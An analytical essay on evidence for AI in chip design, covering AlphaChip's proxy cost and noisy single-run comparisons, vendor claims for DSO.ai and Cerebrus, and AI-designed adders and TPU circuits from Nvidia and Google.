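| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −321.9 |

On this circuit, the layout with the better proxy cost has the worse total negative slack in 13 of the 15 possible pairs among the six layouts. A designer choosing between two of them would usually have done better on this measure by picking the one with the worse proxy cost.

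The most extreme entry, annealing's −3,012.8, is probably an unlucky run. In the 2023 study, six annealing runs on the same design in the same process ranged from −473 to −1,881 and averaged about −1,250. Using that average instead would still leave 12 of the 15 pairs reversed. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, annealing had a better proxy cost than fine-tuned AlphaChip and also a much better total negative slack, −425 against −1,449.

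A better test of the proxy cost is whether it can rank layouts from a single method. For 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, the update's rank correlations with proxy cost are 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. This means that in a random pair of these layouts, the one with the better proxy cost also has less wire about 70 percent of the time, uses less power 66 percent of the time and has better total negative slack 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

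Goldie and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this test, which used 15 layouts at 45 nanometres and found correlations of 0.26, 0.05 and 0.05. They pointed out that it covered only one design in an old process, and that the researchers had excluded layouts with a high proxy cost without explanation. The second point is fair, because leaving out bad layouts usually makes a correlation look weaker. But a search method mostly chooses among fairly good layouts, so the proxy's accuracy matters most there. The switch to 7 nanometres raised the correlations with wire length and power and barely changed the one with total negative slack.

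Google's team also argues that machine learning often relies on targets only loosely related to the goal. Language models, for example, are trained to guess the next word, which is a noisy signal of what their developers want. The comparison would be reassuring if improving the proxy cost reliably improved the finished chip on average. Improving it does seem to reduce wire length, at least on Ariane, but there is little sign that it improves timing. Google's team and its critics have both had to rely on the commercial tool for the final answer.

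Other researchers are trying to replace the formula. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that good macro placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics. It favours methods that learn the reward from experts' layouts.

### Where AlphaChip did better

Three designs in three technologies gave nine test cases with post-route results. Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuned AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six of them. The figures in their table support at most five, and the count reaches six only if each case uses the better of AlphaChip's two runs, one from scratch and one fine-tuned. Either way, AlphaChip had better total negative slack, which the proxy cost does not include, about as often as it had worse. Annealing had less wire in seven cases and a better proxy cost in six. Its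 layouts also used less power in seven, though never by more than 2.2 percent.

AlphaChip had some success against the other methods too. It had better total negative slack than the commercial placer in three cases, two of them on Ariane. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, it used 14 percent less wire than the human expert, although the expert's layout had better timing. It did worse on the larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool, where the researchers found the experts' layouts better overall in five of six cases.

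AlphaChip also coped slightly better than annealing with a growing circuit. The researchers measured this by joining copies of Google's 7-nanometre Ariane. If *k* copies need *k* times the wire of one copy, a method has lost nothing as the problem has grown, so they calculated the excess as

excess = wire for *k* copies / (*k* × wire for one copy) − 1

With four copies, the excess was 3.7 percent for AlphaChip and 6.4 percent for annealing. Annealing still used 12 percent less wire than AlphaChip on the enlarged circuit, because it had used so much less on the original.

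### How often a single run picks the wrong winner

Most of the comparisons above rest on one run of each method. The researchers repeated the runs for Ariane at 7 nanometres, so we can estimate how often comparing one run of each would mislead.

Nine runs of AlphaChip trained from scratch gave an average total negative slack of −160.0 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 87.7. Ten runs of annealing with different seeds gave an average of −93.7, with a standard deviation of 33.5. Annealing was therefore better by 66.3 nanoseconds on average. If the results of both methods follow a normal distribution, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

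√(87.7² + 33.5²) ≈ 93.9

The average gap is 66.3 / 93.9 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations. A normal distribution falls more than that far below its average about 24 percent of the time, so comparing one run of each would give the wrong winner about one time in four. The actual results are similar, and AlphaChip was ahead in 19 (21 percent) of the 90 possible pairings of its nine runs with the ten annealing runs.

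Wire length is far less noisy. Annealing used 11 percent less wire on average, and its worst run used less than AlphaChip's best, so one run of each would have been enough to show that annealing used less.

Even 19 runs do not fully establish which method has the better timing on this one small circuit. Cheng and colleagues describe annealing's advantages as statistically significant, and they clearly are for wire length and proxy cost. For total negative slack, a timing measure, the gap between the averages is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline.

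The same problem weakens the count of AlphaChip's wins on timing. Ariane at 7 nanometres counts as a win because fine-tuned AlphaChip got −105.0 in a single run and annealing got −141.1. But annealing averaged −93.7 over ten seeds, so a typical annealing run would have beaten that AlphaChip result. The researchers did not repeat the fine-tuned runs, so nobody knows whether −105.0 was typical of AlphaChip.

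Some of the noise comes from the program that groups standard cells into clusters before AlphaChip or annealing starts, because it can group them differently each time. The researchers made five different clusterings of one circuit and ran the same annealing program on each, and total negative slack ranged from −73 to −220. Across 30 layouts that combined different clusterings with different annealing seeds, total negative slack averaged −106.5, with a standard deviation of 52.3. With those figures for annealing, the chance of picking the wrong winner rises to about 30 percent.

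AlphaChip can also produce a usable layout in one run and fail to converge in the next, on the same machine with the same seed. Annealing, by contrast, gives exactly the same layout whenever someone repeats it with the same seed in the same software environment, and other researchers have reproduced the San Diego team's annealing results.

### What each method costs to run

To compare methods that use different hardware, the researchers counted one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, as Google's team had done in 2021, and multiplied by the running time. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the totals were:

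| Method | Running time (hours) | CPU-hour equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 56.8 | 19,068 |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 | 896 |
| Commercial placer | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| RePlAce | 0.31 | 0.3 |

Fine-tuned AlphaChip thus used 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as the commercial placer. The conversion between the two types of processor is rough, but no reasonable conversion would reverse the order. The count also understates AlphaChip's computing. It includes 256 processor threads for the collectors, although the machines had 576 in total, and it leaves out Google's pre-training.

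At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues cite, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on masks would gladly pay $2,100 for a better layout of one block. Time is a bigger drawback, because engineers repeat macro placement many times as a design changes. They can try more floorplans with a tool that finishes in 20 minutes than with one that takes days.

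The researchers estimate that the hardware Google suggests trains the agent about 2.6 times as fast as theirs, which would cut their 64 hours to about 25. Training for the 200 rounds that Google suggests, instead of 400, would halve that to about 12 hours. That is much closer to the six hours in the *Nature* paper, though the method would still be far slower than the commercial placer.

### From less wire to less power

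Of all the measures, wire length differs most between methods, and researchers can compare it most reliably. But shorter wires benefit customers only if they make the chip use less power, run faster or cost less. The San Diego results allow a direct check of how much a reduction in wire length lowers the reported power.

The table compares the commercial placer with fine-tuned AlphaChip in the two older technologies. A negative number means the commercial placer's layout used less.

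| Design and process | Difference in wire | Difference in power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane, 45 nm | −19% | +1.9% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | −30% | −3.1% |
| MemPool, 45 nm | −9% | −3.6% |
| Ariane, 12 nm | −16% | −0.7% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | −34% | −5.1% |
| MemPool, 12 nm | −14% | −8.2% |

On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, 30 percent less wire meant about 3 percent less power. On Ariane, wire length had almost no relation to power, and at 45 nanometres the layout with less wire used more power. Wires account for only part of a block's power. The memories and logic gates draw power wherever they are placed, and the software can add or enlarge gates to fix timing problems, which offsets some of the saving. MemPool saved the most power for a given reduction in wire, so no single ratio of wire saved to power saved applies to all designs.

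In the 2023 study, researchers randomly swapped macros of the same size in AlphaChip's layouts, which gives a sense of how much macro placement can affect power. On BlackParrot, the swaps increased wire length by 34 percent and power by 6.5 percent. On Ariane, they increased wire length by 16 percent and power by 1.5 percent. Because random swaps raised power by only 1.5 to 6.5 percent, choosing between two competent placements will usually make a smaller difference. MemPool may be an exception, since the layout software failed on every version with swapped macros.

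Under the share rule, the gain for the whole chip is smaller still. If a block uses a fifth of a chip's power, cutting the block's power by 3 percent cuts the chip's power by 0.6 percent.

Speed can depend more on the placement. The target clock period for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres was 1,300 picoseconds. The slowest signal missed its deadline by 230 picoseconds in fine-tuned AlphaChip's layout, 144 in the commercial placer's and 97 in the human expert's. Slowing the clock until every signal arrived on time would give periods of 1,530, 1,444 and 1,397 picoseconds. The expert's layout could then run about 10 percent faster than AlphaChip's, and the commercial placer's about 6 percent faster. These figures come from single runs, and the final gaps would probably be smaller because engineers would fix many of the late signals before tape-out. The gaps would also affect the whole chip's speed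 only if this block limited its clock.

### The 2026 placement contest

Researchers and companies still compete on proxy cost. In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl held a macro placement contest on the 17 IBM circuits from the 2004 benchmark. Entrants had about an hour per circuit, and the leaderboard ranked them by average proxy cost, using the same formula as the San Diego studies. Naveen Venkat reports in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that the winning team averaged 0.9507.

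That is a big improvement on earlier results. In the 2023 San Diego study, the averages over the same 17 circuits work out at 2.43 for AlphaChip trained from scratch, 2.13 for annealing and 1.46 for RePlAce. The Archgen team does not describe any reinforcement learning in its program. The program creates various starting layouts, keeps the most promising, and then tries millions of small moves, recalculating the proxy cost each time and accepting only moves that lower it. In the logs that Venkat cites, it tried 11.7 million moves and accepted about 2 percent. Most of the remaining cost came from congestion, so the team gave congestion five times its official weight when choosing which moves to try.

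The leaderboard cannot show whether these layouts would make better chips. The IBM circuit files that commercial layout tools need are malformed, so the San Diego researchers could not run those tools to get post-route power or timing. They dropped the IBM circuits from the update because the underlying technology is so old.

The contest's published rules provide for a second stage that checks finished layouts. The seven entries with the best proxy costs would go through the full flow of OpenROAD, an open-source layout program, on 45-nanometre designs, and the organisers would judge them on worst slack, total negative slack and area for a $20,000 prize. Venkat gives no post-route figures for the winning program, and the organisers do not appear to have published the results of that stage. The order of the leaderboard could easily change on finished layouts, because on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres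 RePlAce had a much worse proxy cost than annealing but less than a third of the total negative slack.

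## What chip design software vendors report from their customers

AlphaChip and its rivals handle only macro placement. Synopsys and Cadence, two of the three dominant chip design software companies, sell AI products that tune the sequence of tools from synthesis to routing. These products, Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, run the existing tools many times with different settings and keep the best result. The vendors report large gains for their customers, but they rarely publish enough detail to tell how much of a gain comes from AI and how much would come from running the same software as many times without it.

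### How the search works

Design software has hundreds of settings. An engineer can choose how tightly to pack the standard cells, what shape to give the block, how hard the software should work to relieve crowding, and how much the clock signal's arrival time may vary across the block. The best values differ from one design to the next, and testing one choice can take hours or days, so engineers mostly rely on experience and change a few settings at a time. In *CROP*, a study by Duke University and Synopsys, Pan, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tuned 31 settings of a Synopsys tool, which allowed more than 2.8 × 10^15 combinations, too many to test them all.

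DSO.ai automates this trial and error. It picks a set of values, runs the tools, checks the power, timing and area, and uses the results to pick the next set. In the Synopsys talk *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design* (2022), Andersen described this as reinforcement learning and said it could replace more than 100 engineer-months of manual exploration with a few days of computing. Andersen's remark in 2026 that reinforcement learning "hasn't really panned out" was about the algorithms inside the tools, not a search that runs them repeatedly. *ORFS-agent* (2025), a paper that Andrew Kahng co-wrote, instead classes DSO.ai and Cerebrus as Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most promising settings to try next.

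### Why the best of many runs looks like a gain

Suppose a program picks settings at random and learns nothing. Its layouts will still differ, because some settings suit the design better than others and because, as the San Diego experiments showed, even trivial changes alter the outcome. If the layouts' power follows a normal distribution with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *n* runs will have, on average, a power of

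*μ* − *c*(*n*) × *σ*

where *c*(*n*) is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 2.47 for 90. With a standard deviation of 2 percent, the best of 90 runs would use about 5 percent less power than a typical run. If the default settings are about as good as a typical random choice, a company could compare that layout with one default run and report a 5 percent saving from a program that had learned nothing.

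The saving would be real, because the company can manufacture the lucky layout. But random search would have found a layout about as good, and the luck does not carry over to the next version of the design. To measure what the AI adds, researchers have to compare it with random search, or an engineer, given the same number of runs.

Pan and colleagues did this on a proprietary 5-nanometre processor core. The best layout from random search used 135.52 milliwatts after 5 runs and 133.44 after 75, so the 70 extra runs alone saved 1.5 percent. By the formula above, the best of the 75 runs used roughly 3 percent less power than a typical random setting. Optuna and a Bayesian optimiser, two programs that learn from earlier runs, reached 133.24 and 133.17 milliwatts after 75 runs, at most 0.2 percent less than random search.

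The team's own method, CROP, gave a language model the best settings from an earlier 7-nanometre core of the same size and similar architecture. It reduced power to 119.98 milliwatts, 9.9 percent below the best of the other three methods. Without the data from the earlier core, the language model did about as well as the other methods, so most of the gain came from the data. That fits Google's finding that AlphaChip improves when it has been trained on earlier versions of a block.

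The 9.9 percent figure has some weaknesses. The power figures are estimates from a tool that predicts physical results early, not post-route results. The lowest-power layout also had a total negative slack of −3.88 nanoseconds, compared with −2.54 for the layouts with the best timing. The team did not report results for the obvious alternative of reusing the old core's best settings.

*StateTune* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on six small open-source blocks, using Cadence's tools and giving every method the same computing time. The paper's own method, a language model with a memory of past results, had the best overall score on all six blocks. The lowest power it found was 0.6 to 5.1 percent below the lowest found by random search. Two published methods, one of them CROP, each did worse than random search on four blocks. The researchers had to write their own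 versions of both, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

In one run, the winning method's language model proposed 13 firm rules about which settings to use or avoid, and a statistical test supported only one. On two of the six blocks, the method beat the runner-up by less than 2 percent, while its own score varied by 5 to 6 percent between repeated runs. In these two studies, a search that learns beat random choice by a few percent, and by more when it could learn from a closely related chip.

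### What the vendors claim

Synopsys gives the most detail about a 5-nanometre processor core for data centres, which Banerjee (2026) presented at a chip layout conference in *Use of AI/ML in Electronic Design Automation and Engineering Simulation*. With default settings, the software produced a core that ran at 1.75 gigahertz and used 29.8 milliwatts. After 90 runs over two days, Synopsys's DSO.ai produced one that ran at 1.95 gigahertz, 11 percent faster, and used 27.9 milliwatts, 6 percent less.

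Luck could account for the power saving if random settings produced power results with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percent, and for the faster clock if they produced clock speeds with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percent. Getting both in the same layout by luck is less likely, so the search probably found settings that suit this core. Synopsys did not show what 90 random runs would have achieved, so it is unclear whether the search needed to learn anything to find those settings.

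Another Synopsys example has a much better baseline, a design that engineers had spent months and hundreds of trials tuning by hand. DSO.ai found a layout with 30 percent lower leakage, the power that transistors waste even when they are not switching. Andersen showed this case in January 2022, and it reappeared in Diamantidis (2024), in *AI-Assisted Chip Design*, and in Banerjee's 2026 talk. If leakage made up a fifth of the chip's total power, this saving would cut the total by 6 percent. The search could also vary the properties of the standard cells, and Synopsys does not say whether the engineers could too.

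Banerjee also lists gains by unnamed customers, including 25 percent lower power, 12 percent smaller area and tripled productivity. The list gives only each chip's type and process, such as a 28-nanometre image sensor. Another slide in the talk gives DSO.ai's power reduction as "up to 12%", without explaining why this is lower than the 25 percent on the customer list.

When a vendor chooses its best customer results to publish, those results can be far above the average. Synopsys announced in February 2023 that customers had completed 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai. If the power savings on 100 projects averaged 5 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best project would save about 17 percent. The number of tape-outs is also weak evidence of the size of the gain, because a chip can count even if DSO.ai improved only one small block.

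The chip company AMD has let Synopsys use its name. In a 2026 news release about a World Economic Forum award, Synopsys reported that its AI tools had roughly doubled AMD's productivity in design and verification, halved the time to sign-off and cut overall design costs by a factor of five. The productivity and cost figures are hard to reconcile, because doubling productivity halves the engineering hours for a given design, which would halve the cost only if engineers' time were the whole cost. A fivefold cut would need large savings elsewhere, and Synopsys does not say where. An AMD executive quoted in the release confirms shorter design times and higher productivity but gives no figures. The award programme selects successful projects, so AMD's experience is probably better than average.

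At the Design Automation Conference in July 2026, the vendors moved on to autonomous agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Burke (2026) collected the main claims for the analyst firm Futurum in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Synopsys said its verification agent reaches validated RTL code up to 50 times faster, and Cadence had earlier claimed a speedup of more than 40 times for its own agent. In an early trial at AMD, a Synopsys agent shortened debugging cycles by 25 to 40 percent.

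Verification takes only about half of a project's time, so even if the agent did all of it 50 times faster, the project would finish just 1.96 times as fast. The AMD figure is smaller but more believable, since it comes from a named company's work. If debugging took half of verification time, cutting it by 25 to 40 percent would shorten the project by 6 to 10 percent. Cadence's figures for its new circuit board and packaging agent are also smaller for broader measures: up to 20 times faster physics simulation, up to 15 times faster design work, and up to twice as fast to market.

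The table shows how much the vendors' accounts disclose about each claim.

| Claim | Design | Baseline | Number of runs | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSO.ai: 11% faster clock and 6% less power | Type, size and process | Default settings | 90 | No |
| DSO.ai: 30% lower leakage | No | Best manual result | Manual trials only (hundreds) | No |
| DSO.ai customers: 25% lower power | Product type and process | No | No | No |
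| AMD: productivity doubled, sign-off time halved, cost cut fivefold | No | No | No | No |
| Synopsys agent: validated code up to 50 times faster | No | No | No | No |
| AMD debugging: cycles 25–40% shorter | No | No | No | Range only |

Siemens, the third large vendor, gives slightly more context for its claim that an AI agent made library characterisation more than ten times faster. Library characterisation measures how a factory's standard cells behave at different voltages and temperatures. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) compares the agent with a manual process that took several engineers and weeks of computing, but does not name the library or the customer. For the 50-fold claim, Burke included named customers and audited baselines among the things still to watch for.

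### Why outsiders cannot check

To run the missing comparisons, an outsider would need a licence for the tool as well as the customer's design and the factory's process files, both of which are usually confidential. Public designs are a poor substitute because, according to Goldie and colleagues, the fully open ones typically use older 28-, 45- or even 130-nanometre processes.

Licences often forbid customers to publish test results. Sigasi, which sells code-editing software to chip designers, quotes a Synopsys licence that bars customers from disclosing the results of "any benchmarking" to third parties, and says the other large vendors do the same. Synopsys' *HAPS Terms & Conditions*, for its prototyping hardware, contain a similar ban. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023), from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation,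 attributes a "chilling effect" on progress in chip design to vendors' restrictions.

Researchers can still compare search methods that run on top of one vendor's software, as Li and colleagues did with Cadence's. But testing DSO.ai against random search would benchmark DSO.ai itself, so under a clause like the one Sigasi quotes, a customer would need Synopsys' consent to publish the results.

Vendors leave out run counts and fair baselines, though they could report both without revealing a customer's design. CROP, written partly by three Synopsys researchers, reports random search results, the number of runs and the power in milliwatts for a secret processor core. Synopsys could publish the same figures for DSO.ai.

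### What paying customers know

The vendors can reply that their customers have already checked the gains. A chip company can run DSO.ai on its own blocks, compare the results with its engineers' work and stop paying for the tool if the results are poor. It also loses money on expensive masks if it accepts a bad layout. Burke argues that demand from chip companies, rather than the vendors' marketing, is driving the adoption of design agents, citing Nvidia and AMD.

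This is good evidence that the tools are worth having. A large chip company could easily write its own random search, so if it pays for DSO.ai, it probably gets something more, which could be better layouts or convenience. Even a search that learned nothing would be useful if it ran all weekend without supervision and freed engineers for other work. The customer would then get the same chip sooner or with fewer people, as well as the gain from extra runs.

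Sales and renewals are weaker evidence about the size of the gain because customers have few alternatives. The same three companies have dominated the market since the late 1980s, according to EDACafe's (2023) summary of an article by Wally Rhines, a former head of one of them. Some of the endorsements come from business partners. Nvidia supplies the AI software and processors that all three vendors used to build their new agents, so it benefits when those agents sell. AMD was still evaluating one of the Synopsys agents when the companies announced its early results. Futurum, Burke's employer, discloses that it does or has done paid work for many technology companies.

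### First-silicon success and late projects

If AMD's reported gains were typical, chip projects in general should be running more smoothly. The best-known measure of this is a survey that Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group have run since 2007. It tracks how many projects succeed with their first silicon and how many finish late. The latest edition came out in September 2026.

| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
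| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical level | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

The historical and 2022 figures come from Siemens and from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, which also gives the share of late projects for 2024. Both measures worsened while AI spread through the industry. By 2026, most respondents were using AI for at least some of their verification work.

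Part of the decline may come from a change in the survey. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the organisers recruited respondents from industry mailing lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024. The 24 and 14.4 percent figures therefore come from groups recruited in different ways. This change does not affect the fall from 14.4 to 5 percent, which is probably too large to be chance, since the 2026 figure comes from 320 people working on custom chips and has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But some questions in the 2024 survey had many missing answers, and a particularly large number of the 2026 respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right.

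The survey cannot show whether AI tools help, because it has no record of how the same projects would have gone without them. If growing complexity alone would have cut first-silicon success from 14 percent to 2 percent and AI tools raised it to 5 percent, the survey would give the same result as if complexity had cut it to 5 percent and the tools had done nothing. Comparing AI users with non-users would not settle this either, because teams with the hardest chips may be the most likely to try AI. Siemens EDA's Harry Foster, who presented the results, warns that they do not establish what caused the decline. The company's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, software and power management, which separate tests of each part can miss. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in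 presenting verification as an urgent problem.

First-silicon success is also a poor test of DSO.ai and Cerebrus because better layout settings do not fix logic errors, which are still a major reason for making a chip again. A tool could cut a chip's power by 10 percent without changing its chance of working the first time. Lateness is a more relevant measure for tools that claim to save time, but a team that saves three months may use that time to attempt a more ambitious chip and still finish late.

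## AI-designed circuits inside Nvidia and Google chips

Nvidia and Google have said more than the software vendors about where AI changed their chips. In a few cases, an AI system designed or simplified a small arithmetic circuit that the company then put into a product. Nvidia did this in the H100 generation of its graphics processors, and Google did it in its TPUs, which also contain AlphaChip layouts. Engineers can prove that such a circuit works by using software to check that it gives the same answers as a trusted one. The companies have published far less about how much the circuits improved the whole chip.

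### How an agent builds an adder

An adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers. The slow part is the carry. If the circuit works from right to left, as people do on paper, each column has to wait for the carry from the column before it, and a 64-bit adder has 64 columns. A prefix adder shortens the wait by working out the carries for groups of columns at the same time. For each column, with input bits *a* and *b*, it first computes

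*g* = *a* AND *b* (the column generates a carry)

*p* = *a* XOR *b* (the column passes on a carry that arrives from the right)

It then merges neighbouring groups. If H is the group on the left and L the group on the right, the merged group has

*G* = *G*(H) OR (*P*(H) AND *G*(L))

*P* = *P*(H) AND *P*(L)

The merged group produces a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes it on. The grouping does not affect the answer, so designers can choose any grouping. With four columns, merging one column at a time takes three operations in three successive steps. Merging the two leftmost columns at the same time as the two rightmost takes four operations but only two steps. Extra operations take up chip area, but having fewer steps usually saves time.

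Engineers draw a grouping as a prefix graph, with one node per operation. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional nodes, so there are 2^465 ways to include or omit them, although many are not valid adders. Engineers have used regular patterns since the 1960s, and later researchers have searched for better irregular ones.

In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a reinforcement learning agent at Nvidia to do this search. The agent starts with a simple known graph and adds or removes one node at a time. After each move, a program inserts any missing node that another node needs as an input, so the graph is always a correct adder. Synthesis software then turns the graph into logic gates, adjusts their sizes and measures the circuit's area and delay. The agent's reward is the reduction in each. The team trained agents with 15 different weightings of area against delay to produce adders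 ranging from small to fast.

AlphaChip's reward comes from a formula, whereas PrefixRL's comes from synthesis software of the kind engineers use to build the circuit. The Nvidia team tested how much this mattered by training other agents on a simple formula for area and delay. By that formula, the agents' fastest 32-bit adder was 11.7 percent smaller than the best one that earlier researchers had found with simulated annealing. But after synthesis, a regular pattern from 1960 could be both faster and smaller than the adders from either search. AlphaChip's formula, a proxy cost for macro placement, can likewise give better scores to designs that turn out worse.

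Using the real software takes a lot of computing, since synthesizing each 64-bit candidate takes about 36 seconds. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports more than 32,000 GPU hours for the 64-bit case, with 256 ordinary processors alongside each GPU. If that ratio held throughout, the ordinary processors ran for a combined 8 million hours or so. At roughly four cents an hour, the rate implied by the San Diego team's annealing run, they would have cost about $330,000. A large chip company can easily afford this, especially since it can reuse the finished circuit in every chip it makes.

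### Where the 25 percent comes from

Nvidia reports that its best 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than the one from a leading commercial design tool at the same delay. That was the largest gap among adders of different speeds. In the research paper, too, savings were largest where the adder had to be very fast. The maximum saving over earlier published designs was 16.0 percent at 32 bits and 30.2 percent at 64 bits, but at most speeds the 32-bit saving was only 2 to 8 percent.

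The agents trained with free software and a 45-nanometre cell library. The researchers then synthesised seven of the resulting adders with a commercial tool and an industrial 8-nanometre library. The adders beat the tool's own designs at every delay tested except the shortest, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely exploited quirks of the training software.

The tests assumed all input bits arrive at the same time. In a real chip they often do not, and an adder that works well for one arrival pattern may work poorly for another. The agents also did not optimise power, although Nvidia says power closely follows area in these circuits.

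In *PrefixAgent*, Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested uneven arrival times. They compared their own version of PrefixRL with a classical 2007 algorithm, which minimises area when each bit has its own deadline, and with a 2024 tree search method. Each method had to meet the same delay target, with up to 1 percent leeway. The table gives the area of the resulting adders in square micrometres.

| Adder and arrival pattern | Classical algorithm (2007) | PrefixRL | Tree search (2024) |
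| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, lower half first | 236 | 222 | 217 |
| 32-bit, lower half first | 461 | 445 | 438 |
| 54-bit, lower half first | 761 | 726 | 707 |
| 64-bit, lower half first | 1,130 | 1,078 | 1,045 |
| 16-bit, random | 220 | 212 | 207 |
| 32-bit, random | 490 | 463 | 463 |
| 54-bit, random | 739 | 679 | 668 |
| 64-bit, random | 1,134 | 1,104 | 1,075 |

PrefixRL's adders were 3 to 8 percent smaller than the classical algorithm's, but never smaller than the tree search's. The comparison may be unfair to PrefixRL because Zuo and colleagues let it try 5,000 designs for each target, while Nvidia's 64-bit training ran for 500,000 steps. Nvidia also did not build PrefixRL for uneven arrival times.

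For their own method, Zuo and colleagues trained a language model to choose changes to the grouping and call tools that carry them out. Its 64-bit adders were about 13 percent smaller than those from their version of PrefixRL. But against a commercial synthesis tool in a 32-nanometre process, the savings were only 3 to 6 percent across all the sizes they tried. The commercial tools, manufacturing processes and arrival times differ between the two studies, so these figures do not contradict Nvidia's 25 percent. They suggest that 25 percent is near the top of the range and a few percent is more typical when the alternative is a good modern tool.

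### AlphaEvolve's changes to the TPU

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve code by trial and error (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier versions from its database, along with their scores. The model proposes edits, the scoring program tests the result, and promising versions go into the database for later rounds. The 2025 work used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produces many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro.

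Google gave AlphaEvolve the hardware code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing its function. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. As an illustration, the sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 30, which fits in 5 bits, so if a circuit uses 8 bits to store it, three are always zero.

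Google's designers confirmed that the change was correct, and the company put it into an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same improvement. If those tools would have removed the bits anyway, AlphaEvolve may not have made the finished chip smaller or more efficient. The benefit would then be cleaner code earlier in the process.

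Google DeepMind made a stronger claim in *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), a post in which Jeff Dean said that the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for optimising TPU designs. The post does not identify the circuit, give its area or power, or make clear whether it is the 2025 rewrite or a new design. Google Cloud also credits AlphaEvolve with more efficient arithmetic circuits for the next TPUs, but gives no figure.

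Google has published gains for whole TPUs, but it has not said how much of them came from AI-made circuits. *Arm Axion Heads Google's 8th-Gen TPUs as Cloud Pivots to Agentic AI* (James, 2026) reports that the training version of the eighth-generation TPU has 2.7 times the price-performance of its predecessor. That generation also introduced separate training and inference chips and new specialised units, so the 2.7 figure does not measure AlphaEvolve's contribution.

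### What a proof of equivalence covers

A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take around 10^22 years. Engineers instead use formal equivalence checking, in which software connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their answers differ. A solver then either finds an input that produces a 1, which exposes a bug, or proves that no such input exists. To make this manageable, the software looks for internal signals that match in the two circuits and proves the match piece by piece.

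Zuo and colleagues checked all their adders this way with ABC, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley. PrefixRL instead builds only valid prefix graphs, which always compute the right sum. Google has not said which checks it ran on the TPU circuit, but Google DeepMind (2025) says the rewrite had to pass robust verification that its function was unchanged.

Such checks matter because language models make mistakes with circuits of this kind, and a method can still work despite many bad proposals if a checker rejects them all. Zuo and colleagues also tried PrefixLLM, an earlier method in which a language model writes out the whole prefix graph. It kept returning the simplest adder or a copy of its starting point, and above 16 bits it never produced a valid new design.

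This makes the evidence of correctness better than in most other cases of AI in chip design, because an outsider with the two circuits could repeat the proof without trusting anyone's statistics. But the proof needs a trusted circuit to compare with, so it suits a rewrite of an existing part better than an entirely new one. It also gets much harder for some circuits, notably large multipliers, where the two versions may have few internal signals in common.

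Proving that the new circuit is equivalent to the old one doesn't show that it is smaller or faster. As with AlphaChip, the company's decision to ship it is poor evidence of how large the gain is. Once a proof has ruled out wrong answers, swapping in a new adder costs little, and a company would do it for a saving of 1 percent.

### From the circuit to the chip

Suppose adders take up 2 percent of a chip's logic area and AI makes every one of them 25 percent smaller. The logic shrinks by

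0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

If logic covers half the chip and memory and connections cover the rest, shrinking the logic by 0.5 percent shrinks the chip by 0.25 percent. These shares are invented to show the scale. Even if the full 0.5 percent became extra performance, it would equal about five days of progress for a company whose chips double in performance every two years.

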